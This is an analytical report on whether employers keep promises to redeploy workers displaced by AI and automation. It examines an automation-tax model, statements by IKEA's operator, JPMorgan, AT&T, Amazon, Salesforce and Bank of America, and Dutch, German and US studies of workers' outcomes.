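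Their solution is a tax on each automated task, equal to the lost sales that a firm imposes on its rivals:

ℓ × (1 − 1/N) = 0.35 × 0.9 = 0.315

A tax of 31.5% of a wage on each automated task would lead each firm to automate 35% of its tasks. A tax on profits would not change how much firms automate, because it takes the same share of profit at every level of automation, so the most profitable level stays the same. A universal basic income would not change it either, because people receive it whether or not they have lost a job.

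Firms might still oppose the automation tax. In the example, each would pay about 110 wages in tax, and unless the government returned the money, its profit would be 49 wages lower than with no automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas prefer to spend the money on displaced workers, such as by retraining them. If that helped them recover 60% of their lost income, the tax needed would fall to 18% of a wage. The government would also have to stop firms from moving the work abroad and measure automation inside firms, which Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think it could do through payroll records and audits.

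### How far the model applies to redeployment

The model assumes that each automated task means one laid-off worker. Every firm has a fixed number of tasks, each done by either AI or a person, so a displaced worker has no other job in the firm to move to. This rules out the redeployment that companies promise. It also leaves out the optimists' main hope, that a firm with lower costs will grow and need people in other jobs.

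Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas do not model moves within a firm, but their example can be extended to include them. Suppose a displaced worker could move to another job in the same firm, where the work would be worth less than the wage. Keeping that worker preserves spending equal to 35% of the wage, and the firm receives a tenth of that spending. Leaving aside severance and hiring costs, the firm would keep the worker only if it lost no more than 3.5% of the wage. The ten firms together would benefit as long as the loss was below 35%. Competition could therefore reduce redeployment even where other jobs exist, though a firm would still fill any job in which the worker was worth the full wage.

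Firms in the model also choose only once, and at the same time, so the relational-contract condition, under which a firm keeps its word to protect future cooperation, can't operate. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that repeating the game would not help much because automation is hard to observe and to undo. This is a reasonable point about rival firms, but the model leaves out how employees might respond. Employees can see whether their colleagues got other jobs, and they can quit or stop helping with the next system.

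The result depends heavily on how much workers spend in the sector that laid them off. Half of their income is far more than most people spend on banking or software. If the figure were 5%, the ten firms would automate about 70% of tasks, only slightly more than the 66.5% that would be best for them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a single-sector model understates the problem because laid-off workers spend less everywhere. They are probably right, but then an agreement would have to cover most of the economy, not just ten firms in one industry.

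They also acknowledge that by March 2026 too few workers had been displaced to produce the pattern their theory predicts, in which profits fall as mass layoffs spread. The sceptics' case doesn't depend on that pattern, however. In the table, a firm that holds back gives up about 50 wages of profit whatever its rivals do, because it forgoes ordinary cost savings. An employer with thin margins may be unable to afford that for long.

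### Jamie Dimon on banning mass replacement

An employer's support for a rule that binds all companies would fit this theory. In *JPMorgan CEO Jamie Dimon says he welcomes government ban on mass-firing people*, Fore (2026) reports that Dimon told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that he would accept government bans on replacing masses of workers with AI. "We would agree—if we have to do that to save society," he said. He also expected JPMorgan to employ fewer people in five years, and said he had a plan to retrain and relocate staff and support their incomes. He gave self-driving trucks, which could displace about 2 million American drivers, as an example of a change that needed phasing in.

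In the model, a chief executive could cut jobs and welcome limits on all firms without contradiction. A firm that held back alone would lose 38 instead of gaining 12, whereas a rule that held all ten firms to 35% would give each a gain of 61. Dimon's stated worry was civil unrest, not lost customers, but unrest poses a similar problem because each employer adds only a little to it and all of them suffer the consequences.

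The theory does not support a complete ban, though, since even the joint optimum in the example involves automating 35% of tasks. Dimon's remark was also conditional and required nothing of him. If JPMorgan backed a specific bill that limited its own job cuts, that would be much better evidence that he wants a binding rule.

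## What happened at firms that made the promise

JPMorgan, AT&T, Amazon, Salesforce, Bank of America and IKEA's main operator have all made public statements about retraining or redeploying staff, or about sparing them from AI. The statements range from a training target to a claim made after the jobs had gone. All six report totals, such as how many people they trained or employ, but none appears to have published what happened to the individual workers whose jobs disappeared.

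### IKEA's 8,500 call-centre workers

Ingka Group, which runs most of the world's IKEA stores, introduced a chatbot called Billie in 2021 to answer routine questions, such as when a store opens. In a release of 29 June 2023, *AI and Remote Selling bring IKEA design expertise to the many*, Ingka said that "8,500 call centre co-workers have been reskilled" in areas such as interior design, online sales and solving unusual problems.

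This was a report of training already done, and Ingka does not seem to have promised redeployment beforehand. It came closest when Ulrika Biesèrt, its people and culture manager, said it was committed to strengthening its workers' employability "in Ingka or elsewhere". Reuters had interviewed her earlier that month for *IKEA bets on remote interior design as AI changes sales strategy*, which quotes the statement without "or elsewhere". The longer version would let Ingka meet its commitment by preparing workers for jobs at other companies. When Reuters asked whether more AI was likely to mean fewer staff, Biesèrt made no commitment and replied, "That's not what we're seeing right now."

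It is also unclear how many of the 8,500 moved to a different job. Reuters reported that Ingka had trained all of them as interior design advisers. *Inside Ikea's big bet on humans in the age of AI* (Zillman, 2026) describes two groups: some advise customers on designing rooms, and others handle harder queries. Richard Richardson, who works at Ingka's centre in Sheffield, attended a two-week "kitchen school" and many other courses, but his team still mainly solves customers' problems. He probably does more skilled work in the same job. Neither Ingka nor Zillman says how many workers are in each group.

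The 8,500 jobs were not about to disappear, either. Ingka reported that from 2021 to 2023 Billie resolved about 47% of the enquiries it received, or 3.2 million. If each would have taken an employee ten minutes, Billie saved about 530,000 hours, roughly the work of 170 full-time staff over two years. Even if the true figure were several times higher, most of the 8,500 employees would still have had plenty of their old work to do. Billie now assists 74% of the customers who use it, according to Zillman, so it may be replacing more labour than it did then.

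Ingka was also short of people at the time. The pandemic pushed customers online, Ingka's call centres received up to three times their normal volume of queries, and the company had a new sales channel to staff. Zillman reports that sales through the remote centres rose from €1.08 billion to €1.25 billion in the last financial year.

These sales figures are hard to compare with earlier ones, because Ingka had already reported €1.3 billion for the year to August 2022. State of AI's *IKEA Really Did Retrain 8,500 Workers Instead of Firing Them* (2026), published on a site run by a marketing company, suggests that Ingka changed what it counts. Remote selling has given people work, but by the article's calculation it makes up only about 3% of Ingka's revenue, compared with 3.3% in 2022 and a target of 10% by 2028.

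The case fits the optimists' view that a firm will redeploy people when it has profitable work for them. It is weak evidence that promises make a difference, since the training came before any public commitment. Zillman also points out that Ingka is privately owned, so it can try things that might anger shareholders at a listed company.

In March 2026 Ingka announced that 800 roles in its group offices might become redundant. Those roles are about 0.5% of its 166,000 jobs. In *Creating a simpler, more resilient IKEA for the future* (2026), Ingka said it wanted to make decisions faster and lower its costs and prices, and did not mention AI. Eurofound's *Ikea, Internal restructuring in World* (2026), a factsheet from the EU agency that tracks large job cuts, puts most of the losses in Sweden and the Netherlands and gives March 2027 as the expected end date. According to Zillman, none of the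 cuts affected the remote-sales centres.

Ingka therefore broke no commitment to its call-centre staff. But its treatment of the 800 office workers shows that its general statements about reskilling guarantee little. In the same announcement, Ingka promised to invest in reskilling "to ensure we have the right competence" and said it expected up to 20 new stores to create 500 jobs. The announcement did not offer the 800 workers either the training or the jobs.

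Three months later, the local news site MONTCO.Today ran an article headlined *IKEA's AI Bet Paid Off, and Nobody Lost Their Job* (2026). That may be true of the call centres, but Ingka's release and Zillman's article don't report how many of the 8,500 have left since their training or how their pay changed. Parag Parekh, Ingka's chief digital officer, did not rule out future layoffs when Zillman asked, though he thought the wider economy was more likely to cause them than AI was.

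### JPMorgan: from "always" to "most"

Jamie Dimon's statements about what JPMorgan does for staff displaced by AI have become weaker over time. In early November 2025 he told CNN, "We always redeploy," according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan CEO Sees Headcount Steady Despite AI* (2025). He expected headcount to stay steady or rise if the bank did "a good job".

JPMorganChase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, spoke to investors on 23 February 2026, according to the transcript in the bank's *2026 Company Update* (2026). Business Today quotes him as saying, "We already have huge redeployment plans for our people." He also acknowledged that AI had already displaced some employees, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Jamie Dimon says society should start preparing for AI job displacement*. But in his *Chairman and CEO Letter to Shareholders* (2026), dated 6 April, Dimon wrote that the bank would have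 definitive plans in the future to support and redeploy the people affected.

The most recent statement is from JPMorgan's earnings call on 14 July 2026. AI had cut jobs by as much as 40% in some parts of the bank, according to The Next Web's *Dimon says AI already eliminated 30 to 40 percent of jobs*. "Most of those workers were offered other jobs elsewhere," Dimon said, as quoted in People Matters' *AI has cut staffing by up to 40% in parts of JPMorgan*.

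Dimon often speaks off the cuff, so the change from "always" to "most" may be accidental. It could still affect many people. If a unit cut 400 jobs and "most" meant 60%, 240 people would receive an offer and 160 would not. If three-quarters of the 240 accepted, the bank would redeploy 180 people, fewer than half of those whose jobs were cut. JPMorgan has given no figures for the size of the units or the number of offers and acceptances.

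Jamie Dimon's forecasts of JPMorgan's total headcount have changed too. In January he expected fewer employees within five years. In May he told Bloomberg Television, "I think it will reduce our jobs down the road," according to the Miami Herald's *Jamie Dimon reveals AI impact on JPMorgan's hiring, headcount*. But in July, *Dimon urges calm over fear about AI's impact on jobs* (Revell, 2026) reported him as saying that the bank reskills and redeploys workers rather than cutting headcount.

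Attrition may explain how he can hold both positions. Miami Herald's *How many employees does JPMorgan Chase have in 2026?* (2026) reports that 25,000 to 30,000 people leave the bank each year. If JPMorgan replaced only four out of five of them, its staff would shrink by 5,000 to 6,000 a year without any layoffs or redeployment. The article also reports that, as of May, the bank had not announced major company-wide layoffs in 2026, which does not rule out cuts within a single division.

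The figures that look most like evidence of redeployment come from the February meeting. JPMorgan had 318,512 employees at the end of 2025, 1,279 more than a year earlier, according to Stock Analysis' *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)* (2026). Business Today reports that operations staff fell by 4% and support staff by 2%, while jobs that involve clients or bring in revenue grew by 4%.

Changes in headcount don't show whether people moved from operations to client-facing work. Suppose two banks each start the year with 1,000 operations staff and 1,000 client-facing staff. One retrains 40 operations workers and moves them to client-facing jobs. The other lays off 40 operations workers and hires 40 bankers from a competitor. Both report that operations jobs fell by 4%, client-facing jobs rose by 4% and the total stayed the same.

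JPMorgan hires enough people for the second explanation to be possible. If 25,000 to 30,000 people left in 2025 while headcount rose by 1,279, the bank must have hired roughly 26,000 to 31,000 from outside. In July 2026 its chief financial officer, Jeremy Barnum, gave "growth in front office hiring" as one reason for higher costs, according to the transcript in AllMind's *Q2 2026 JPMorgan Chase & Co Earnings Call* (2026). Some displaced operations staff probably did move to client-facing jobs, but the totals do not show how many.

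JPMorganChase tracks internal moves, and its chief operating officer, Jennifer Piepszak, writes in the bank's *Future-Ready by Design* that they fill "a large share" of thousands of roles each year. She gives no number, and her examples are promotions, such as associate bankers who become market directors. To show how many displaced workers the bank redeploys, a figure would have to cover only people whose previous jobs it had removed. Piepszak also admits that fewer staff "will likely be the outcome in certain jobs", though she says this is not the goal.

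### AT&T's plan to retrain 100,000 people

AT&T made its plan before the current AI boom, so there has been more time to see the results. In 2013, the company found that 100,000 of its 240,000 workers were in roles it probably would not need in ten years, because software was replacing much of the hardware in its network. In response, its Workforce 2020 programme aimed to retrain 100,000 people for new jobs by 2020, at a cost of more than $1 billion. *Can AT&T Retrain 100,000 People?* (Pressman, 2017) quotes Cynthia Marshall, an executive who helped design the programme, on her mandate: "We are taking the people."

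AT&T's programme did not go that far. It offered courses, short internal placements and an online system that showed which jobs were growing and what they paid. Employees had to take the initiative, and they did much of their studying outside working hours. Katherine Newman, a sociologist, called the programme "impressive in a not altogether happy way", because AT&T might eliminate the jobs of people who had no time to study at home. John Donovan, the chief strategy officer, thought it right to leave the choice to employees, and said the company's tools would not help anyone who didn't opt in.

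Retraining at AT&T worked very well for some employees. Nathaniel Meyer monitored old telephone switches at an office near Charlotte, North Carolina. He took an online master's degree in computer science on nights and weekends while AT&T paid the tuition, then became a data scientist at the company's offices in Texas. Many of his experienced colleagues in Charlotte retired, and AT&T did not replace them. The office therefore shrank through both redeployment and attrition, neither of which would show up in a count of completed courses.

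In 2016, AT&T filled more than 40% of 40,000 jobs, or over 16,000, with internal candidates. But Pressman does not report how many of these people came from the 100,000 roles that AT&T expected to disappear. One employee he interviewed, Kara Reeves, was promoted from the retail side of the business to a job leading project teams, but he gives no indication that her old job was at risk.

The Communications Workers of America (CWA), a union that represents many AT&T employees, later tracked the company's headcount using its quarterly reports. According to CWA's *AT&T Cuts More Than 37,000 Family Supporting Jobs* (2020), AT&T cut 37,818 jobs in 2018 and 2019. The calculation depends on removing companies that AT&T bought during that time:

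| | Employees |
|---|---|
| End of 2017 | 254,000 |
| End of 2019, as AT&T reported it | 247,800 |
| Employees who joined through acquisitions in 2018 | 31,618 |
| End of 2019, without acquisitions | 216,182 |
| Fall since the end of 2017 | 37,818 (15%) |

AT&T's reported totals fell by only 6,200, or about 2%. The union had a reason to publicise the larger figure, since it was about to negotiate new contracts for more than 25,000 members, but subtracting the acquisitions is reasonable. The main weakness is that headcount doesn't distinguish layoffs from retirements and resignations, so we can't tell how many of the 37,818 jobs ended against the worker's will.

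The union published the count mainly to attack a different commitment, a pledge by AT&T's then chief executive, Randall Stephenson, to create 7,000 jobs if Congress passed President Trump's corporate tax cuts. A net loss of 37,818 jobs is strong evidence that AT&T did not keep that pledge. It is weaker evidence about the retraining plan, Workforce 2020, because AT&T could have retrained 100,000 people and still cut that many jobs. Workforce 2020 did not guarantee a job to everyone who took a course, and it was separate from the job-offer guarantee in some of AT&T's union contracts.

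Still, the losses suggest that even a very large retraining programme may not spare a company from deep cuts. AT&T had already made about 89% of the reduction by the end of September 2019, the month the hedge fund Elliott Management bought a stake in the company. CWA says Elliott pressed AT&T to eliminate jobs, but that pressure does not explain most of the losses.

### Amazon's training pledge

In July 2019 Amazon pledged $700 million to train 100,000 of its American employees by 2025. It later raised the commitment to $1.2 billion and 300,000 people. The pledge, called Upskilling 2025, covered training for more skilled jobs inside or outside the company. Amazon could therefore count as a success a warehouse worker who trained as a nurse and left, which may well have been a good outcome for the worker but was not redeployment.

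Amazon then announced about 27,000 job cuts, mostly in its offices, between late 2022 and early 2023. It announced another 14,000 corporate cuts in October 2025 and 16,000 in January 2026. These cuts did not break the training pledge, which did not guarantee that anyone would keep their job. Much of the training was for warehouse workers, so it did little for many of the office staff who lost their jobs.

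When Amazon cut jobs in October 2025, it gave most of the affected employees 90 days to look for another job in the company and told its recruiters to favour them over outsiders. They were not guaranteed a job, and they were competing with thousands of colleagues. Amazon does not appear to have published how many of them succeeded. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that AI was not really behind the cuts, so even a firm promise to people displaced by AI might not have covered these employees.

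### Salesforce's missing support jobs

Salesforce, which sells business software, made its claim about redeployment after it had reduced its customer-support staff. In 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast that the company had gone from about 9,000 support workers to 5,000 because it needed fewer people with AI agents. Many news outlets reported this as 4,000 layoffs.

Salesforce disputed that description in February 2026. "Salesforce did not lay off 4,000 employees," a spokesperson said (Bacudo, 2026, *Salesforce disputes reports it cut 4,000 roles over AI*). The spokesperson said the company had restructured parts of customer support over several months, moving some employees to growing parts of the business, leaving some vacancies unfilled and losing other staff through "natural attrition".

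Salesforce named only two outcomes, redeployment and attrition, since leaving a vacancy unfilled is a form of attrition. It gave no number for either, so its statement would be true whether 3,500 people moved to sales and 500 quit, or 500 moved and 3,500 quit. In the first case, the company treated its support staff unusually well. In the second, redeployment played only a minor part.

Salesforce also told Bacudo that it had mainly shifted headcount from support to sales. In corporate budgets, "headcount" often means positions rather than the people in them, so a company can shift headcount by closing a support position in one city and hiring someone new for a sales position in another. Salesforce also sells these AI agents, which gives it a commercial reason to emphasise how much work they can do and a reason to avoid blame for layoffs.

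### Bank of America's reassurance

Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, told the bank's 210,000 employees "You don't have to worry" about AI replacing their jobs. Four months later, after the bank reported a quarterly profit of $8.6 billion, he credited AI with removing 1,000 positions through attrition, according to Yahoo Finance.

If attrition accounted for the whole reduction of 1,000 employees, Moynihan has so far been right that current employees did not need to worry. The reduction was also small, about 0.5% of staff. But attrition is not redeployment, and it can cover job losses from automation only when they are gradual. It would not be enough if AI quickly removed 40% of a department's jobs, the size of the largest cuts Dimon described at JPMorgan.

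### Why the known cases may mislead

Most of the good news in these cases comes from the companies themselves. Ingka counted its own 8,500 trainees, JPMorgan described its own offers and Salesforce described its own restructuring. Companies also choose which employees journalists meet, and they are unlikely to pick someone who failed a course or left after six months.

Favourable examples then spread. Brady (2026), in *Ikea's AI bot didn't replace workers. It made them more valuable*, praises the company for offering "hard numbers that demonstrate growth", though these are sales figures, not outcomes for workers. She says she is hearing more such stories from executives, and mentions a dinner for finance chiefs that Fortune held in partnership with IBM. State of AI found social-media posts from August 2026 that still presented Ingka's 2022 sales figure as current and credited it to the chatbot.

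Publicly known cases can overstate how often firms keep their promises. Suppose 100 firms promise redeployment and 30 follow through. If 15 of those 30 tell a journalist, and outsiders discover 7 of the 70 failures, about two-thirds of the cases the public hears about are successes, even though only 30% of the firms kept their promise.

The sources can also undercount kept promises. Large layoffs make headlines, unions publicise broken promises, and Eurofound's database records job losses but not quiet transfers. A firm that moved 200 clerks to new jobs without announcing it would not appear in any of these sources. The six firms here are also unusually large and well known, with more vacancies than a small employer would have. Their record is a poor guide to how often employers in general keep such promises.

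Many employers could not supply better figures because they do not track redeployments. LHH's *87% of HR Leaders Have Conducted or Plan Layoffs in 2026* (2026) surveyed 3,000 human-resources leaders and more than 8,000 employees in seven countries. Of the leaders, 77% said they had a redeployment programme, but only 30% said their organisation tracks the number of redeployments, and 25% said it measures how long they take. These figures imply that at least six in ten organisations with a programme do not track how many people they redeploy.

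Only 19% of employees told LHH that they had experienced or recognised such a programme. LHH attributes the gap between 77% and 19% to a failure to make programmes visible. That may be partly right, but employees whose jobs have never been at risk have little reason to know about a programme, and the leaders and employees surveyed may not have come from the same organisations. LHH also sells outplacement and redeployment services, so it benefits if employers believe their current arrangements are inadequate. The low share that counts redeployments is more convincing, because human-resources leaders have little reason to understate their own record-keeping.

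LHH's finding that rehiring costs more than redeployment needs similar caution. Only 62% of the employers surveyed track rehiring costs, and 73% of those agreed that rehiring costs more. That is about 45% of all the employers surveyed.

### The test applied to six employers

There are no adequate public figures for any of the six firms on pay, how many people stayed, or what would have happened otherwise. The table therefore covers only the other questions in the test of a kept promise.

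| Employer and statement | Whom it covered, and for how long | What is known about offers and moves | Did the employer keep its word? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingka, 2023: reskilled 8,500 people and committed to employability | Call-centre staff for the training, all staff for employability; no end date | 8,500 trained; number who changed jobs unknown | No clear breach, but the commitment allowed for jobs elsewhere |
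| JPMorgan, 2025–26: "always redeploy", then "huge redeployment plans" | Staff displaced by AI; no end date | "Most" in the hardest-hit units received offers; acceptances unknown | "Always" looks too strong; the plans are too vague to judge |
| AT&T, 2013–20: retrain 100,000 people | Employees who chose to take part; until 2020 | More than 16,000 jobs filled internally in 2016, including promotions | Unclear for the training target; large job losses followed |
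| Amazon, 2019: train 100,000 people, later 300,000 | American employees; until 2025 | Number of trainees who moved within Amazon unknown | Later layoffs did not breach it, because it promised only training |
| Salesforce, 2026: redeployed support staff | Some of about 4,000 support jobs; a claim about the past | No breakdown between redeployment and attrition | Impossible to check without the breakdown |
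| Bank of America, around the end of 2025: "You don't have to worry" | All 210,000 employees; no end date | 1,000 positions gone through attrition; no redeployments reported | No known breach within four months |

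## What happens to employees when their firm automates

The six companies chose what to report about themselves. Tax and social-security records are less selective because they include workers at small and obscure firms and people who left unnoticed. Economists in several countries have used these records to follow employees for years after their employer or industry adopted new technology.

None of these studies records whether an employer had promised anything, so they show only how often firms keep people on when they automate.

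### Automation spending in the Netherlands

The most direct evidence comes from *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025), which links Dutch company accounts to individual workers' records from 2000 to 2016. Statistics Netherlands asks firms each year how much they pay outside specialists for automation. Firms buy things like self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service, but the survey doesn't record which. A 2020 draft by Bessen and colleagues describes the data, which cover 35,567 firms, with about 5 million workers a year, in every private sector except finance.

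Most firms spend little on automation in a normal year and then a lot at once. Bessen and colleagues use these bursts to date the moment a firm automates. A firm has a spike in a given year if

automation costs that year ≥ 3 × the firm's average automation costs in other years

with both sides measured as a share of the firm's average total operating costs. A firm with €10 million in other costs that usually spends €40,000 on automation, or 0.4%, would have a spike if it spent €120,000. If a firm has several spikes, the largest counts as its automation event. About 29% of the firms had at least one spike in the 17 years, and most of those had only one.

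The study follows incumbent workers, meaning people who had worked at the firm for at least three years before the event. They make up 64% of the average firm's staff. Dutch law limited temporary contracts to three years for most of the period, so nearly all of these workers probably had permanent jobs.

Choosing a comparison group was harder. Firms that automate tend to be growing faster than others already. In the Dutch data, employment at these firms grew about two percentage points a year faster than at firms without a spike. Acemoglu (2025) adds that firms adopting robots may expand at the expense of rivals in the same industry. Comparing the two kinds of firm would therefore make automation look better for workers than it is. Bessen and colleagues instead compared incumbents at firms that had just automated with incumbents at firms whose spike came at least five years later. They matched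 people in the same sector and year who had earned similar amounts in each of the three previous years.

Over five years, the average incumbent worker lost wages worth 9% of one year's earnings, according to the published version of the research. The figure was 11% in an early version, *Automatic Reaction* (2019), 10% in the 2020 draft and 8% in another draft.

In the 2020 draft, the loss was about 1% of annual earnings in the year the firm automated and grew by half a percentage point each year, to 3% in the fourth year afterwards. It totaled roughly €4,000, of which unemployment and other benefits replaced about €600.

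Incumbent workers lost money mainly because they worked fewer days. Over the five years, they spent about 13 more days out of work than the comparison group, which averaged 82. Thirteen days is less than 4% of a year, so it seems too little to explain the whole loss. The draft's estimates show no clear fall in daily pay among those with jobs, but a fall too small to detect reliably could account for some of the rest.

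### How many people the Dutch firms kept

In the fourth year after the event, 12.5% of the incumbents still at automating firms left, compared with 8.8% in the comparison group. At those rates, after five years about 51 of every 100 incumbents would have remained at an automating firm and 63 of every 100 at a comparison firm. The gap in leaving rates was narrower in earlier years, so the real difference was probably less than 12 people in 100.

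In the calculation, 49 of every 100 people leave the automating firm, but 37 would have left anyway. This makes it hard to judge a company from outside. A union could reasonably cite the 49 departures as evidence of a broken promise, and the company could reasonably reply that people always move on.

The departures include resignations and early retirements as well as dismissals. Four years after their firm automated, incumbent workers were 0.3 percentage points more likely to have retired early than workers in the comparison group, where the rate was 1.7%.

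The 9% loss is also an average across all incumbents, including those whose work the technology never touched, so some may have lost far more. If a tenth of incumbents bore the whole loss, they would have lost an average of 90% of a year's pay. The published abstract reports larger effects in smaller firms and among older and middle-educated workers. Results on education conflict, though, and *Automation Firm Size and Skill Groups*, which reviews them, cites another Dutch study in which workers with little education did worst.

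The result for small firms fits the idea that larger employers have more vacancies to offer. It also suggests that the average Dutch loss may overstate what workers lose at the very large companies that make the best-known promises.

Recent hires, with less than three years at the firm, lost nothing on average. They may have adapted more easily because they had built up fewer skills specific to the old work. Firms may also have hired some of them in anticipation of automating.

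Bessen and colleagues checked whether something other than automation had caused the losses. Leaving out firms that went through a merger, takeover or restructuring made little difference. Leaving out firms that seemed to have new senior managers made the losses somewhat smaller, which suggests that new managers sometimes bring in both automation and job cuts. This modestly supports the sceptics' worry that a firm may drop its promise once the people who made it have left.

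The main weakness of the Dutch data for studying redeployment is that they don't include occupations. The records would look the same whether an incumbent who stayed had moved from the warehouse to the sales office or kept the same job. The study therefore measures retention, which sets an upper limit on redeployment.

### Reorganisation and retraining in Germany

German records do include occupations. *Technological and Organizational Change and the Careers of Workers* (Battisti, Dustmann and Schönberg, 2023) linked these records to a survey of up to 16,000 firms and followed workers from the 1990s to 2010 at West German firms with at least ten employees.

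Their measure of change is broader than automation. Every three years, the survey asked firms whether they had:

- moved responsibility for decisions to lower levels
- introduced teams with their own responsibilities
- set up profit centres, which are units that keep their own accounts
- merged or restructured departments

Each "yes" counts as one organisational change, so a firm scores from zero to four. Battisti and colleagues argue that these changes usually accompany new technology, such as the computer system a profit centre needs. They also sorted occupations into routine, manual and abstract by the tasks that took up most of the work. For example, they classed warehouse workers' jobs as routine and technicians' jobs as abstract. Abstract jobs paid about a third more.

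After firms reorganised, routine jobs made up a smaller share of their jobs. But the people who had held routine jobs were no more likely than similar workers elsewhere to be out of work three years later. Their earnings had not fallen on average, and many had moved up. The table uses the estimates to show how many people one organisational change affects for every 10,000 who started in a routine job.

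| Effect of one organisational change | After three years | After six years |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer people in routine jobs | 22 | 49 |
| More in abstract jobs at the same firm | 11 | 3 |
| More in abstract jobs at another firm | 4 | 14 |
| More in manual jobs | 4 | 16 |
| More not working | 3 | 15 |

After three years, half of the people the change had moved out of routine work had a more skilled job with the same employer. This is the best evidence in these studies that firms redeploy people when they restructure, and that this can mean promotion.

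However, only about 169 of every 10,000 routine workers in the whole sample were in an abstract job at the same firm three years later, and one organisational change raised that number by just 11. The count excludes anyone who moved from one routine job to another, such as a clerk who went from invoices to payroll, although that would be redeployment too.

The six-year results are less encouraging. By then, most of the extra moves into abstract jobs were to other firms. Some workers may have learned new skills and used them to get a better offer, and others may have lost the new job and found another. The estimate for moves within the same firm is too imprecise to prove that the early gains disappeared. Moves into manual jobs had become about as common as moves into abstract ones. The increase in people not working could be due to chance.

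### Older workers and the firms that retrain

Workers over 55 fared much worse. Among routine workers aged 55 to 59, each organisational change reduced the share still working three years later by 1.3 percentage points. Only about 42% of this age group were still working by then, since many Germans retired early. Most of those who left work because of the change never returned.

Education and skilled work did not protect older workers. Battisti and colleagues found effects of similar size for people over 55 with university degrees and for those already in abstract jobs. They suggest that workers close to retirement have too few years left for the cost of retraining to pay off. Some of these workers may have been glad to go, especially with a good severance offer, but the records don't show who left willingly and who felt pushed.

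Each organisational change raised the share of a firm's employees who received training by 1.3 percentage points, from an average of about 18%. The increase was 3 points for staff with degrees and less than 1 point for those with no qualification beyond school, who probably needed training most.

Some employers were much better than others at moving routine workers up into abstract jobs. In the fuller results published by Battisti and colleagues, organisational change did not improve routine workers' chances of such a move in the quarter of firms that had no apprentices. In a firm where apprentices made up 11% of staff, each change raised those chances by about half a percentage point. Firms that already train apprentices have instructors and courses they can also use to retrain older workers.

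Upward moves within the firm also happened only where the employer recognised a union. German unions advise firms on training and often run subsidised courses, but they don't directly control hiring or layoffs. Battisti and colleagues measured recognition by whether the firm belonged to an employers' association, which usually means it follows a collective agreement on pay. These firms may differ from others in ways the study couldn't measure, so unions may not fully explain the difference.

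These differences suggest that policymakers may learn more about an employer's ability to redeploy people from its training staff, apprentices and record of internal moves than from the wording of its promise.

### Robots in German industry

Industrial robots replace people at particular tasks, which is very different from reorganising a department. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) studied these robots and followed German workers from 1994 to 2014.

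The data showed how many robots each industry had added, but not which plants had bought them. The study therefore estimated each county's exposure from its mix of industries in 1994. Carmakers and their suppliers, for instance, added more than 100 robots per 1,000 workers over the period. A county with a fifth of its jobs in that industry would have an exposure of more than 20 robots per 1,000 workers from that industry alone.

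Slides for an earlier version of *Adjusting to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2018) report that each robot eliminated about two manufacturing jobs and that growth in services made up for the loss. Yet people who already worked in manufacturing stayed with their employer longer where exposure to robots was higher. Many of them moved to different work at the same plant, in occupations that paid more and were less routine. Manufacturers adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young people.

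Average earnings hardly changed. Workers whose plants kept them earned more as they moved into new tasks, but those who had to change plants or leave manufacturing lost a significant amount and did not easily recover. Dauth and colleagues conclude that robots mostly increased inequality between workers who had been similar beforehand.

The gap between these groups probably overstates the benefit of redeployment, because plants choose whom to keep and are likely to have kept people who would have done better anyway. The effect on pay is less settled than the effect on job stability. *German Robots*, an earlier draft by the same researchers, found that workers in exposed industries kept their jobs at the cost of lower wages.

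Two findings suggest that German employers kept workers partly under pressure. The slides list both retraining and the legal cost of firing as reasons people moved within firms. In the published study, manufacturing job losses were concentrated in areas with weaker unions.

### Why the Dutch and German results differ

Dutch incumbents lost earnings when their firm automated, while German routine workers, on average, did not. By the third year, the Dutch incumbents were losing about 2.5% of their annual earnings. The German estimates are precise enough to rule out an average loss of 1% after three years, even at a firm that made three organisational changes, so the difference isn't just statistical noise.

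| | Dutch automation study | German reorganisation study |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as the event | A spike in spending on automation | Up to four kinds of reorganisation |
| Workers followed | Incumbents with three or more years at the firm, in any job | People in routine jobs, however recently hired |
| Comparison group | Workers at firms that automated at least five years later | Similar workers at firms that reorganised less or not at all |
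| Average effect on earnings | Loss of 9% of a year's pay over five years | No clear loss after three or six years |
| Older workers | Larger losses, more early retirement | More people leaving work for good |
| Can the data show a move within the firm? | No | Yes, if the type of work changed |

The difference in technology probably matters most. Dutch firms with a spike had paid for systems meant to do work that people had done, whereas a German firm could score two points by merging two departments and creating some teams, without automating anything. The Dutch study supports this explanation, because when Bessen and colleagues repeated their analysis for spikes in computer spending, they found no loss of earnings and no increase in departures. Computer spending is closer to what the German survey recorded, since German firms that reorganised also tended to invest in information technology.

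The choice of workers studied also contributes. The Dutch study's main result excludes recent hires, the group that lost nothing. Long-serving workers are older on average, and older workers did badly in both countries.

German institutions may explain some of the remaining difference. Robots replace labour much as Dutch automation does, yet German manufacturing workers mostly stayed with their employers. Employment protection alone does not explain this, because most of the Dutch incumbents also had permanent contracts. Apprenticeships and union involvement in training are more likely explanations, given how much they mattered among German firms. But the robot study measures exposure by industry, so many of its "exposed" workers were at plants that had bought few robots or none. The average effect would therefore look milder than the effect on people who worked beside the robots.

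The comparison group seems to matter less. German firms that reorganised were larger and paid better than others, which could have made the results look better than they were. To allow for this, Battisti and colleagues compared the same firm in periods when it did and did not reorganise, and their conclusions held.

An American or British policymaker should therefore be careful with the German evidence. It shows that firms can restructure on a large scale without workers losing out on average, but in a country where firms have trainers on site and collective agreements cover most workers. AI that takes over whole tasks also seems more like the Dutch automation spikes than like a merger of departments.

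### American patents and telephone operators

The United States has weaker job protection and fewer apprenticeships than Germany. It also has no survey like the Dutch one, so Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, measured technology through patents. They used the AI model GPT-4 to sort each occupation's tasks into routine and non-routine, then compared the task descriptions with the text of breakthrough patents. A patent counts as labour-saving for an occupation if it resembles the routine tasks, and as labour-augmenting if it resembles the non-routine ones, because it is then more likely to help people do the work than to replace them.

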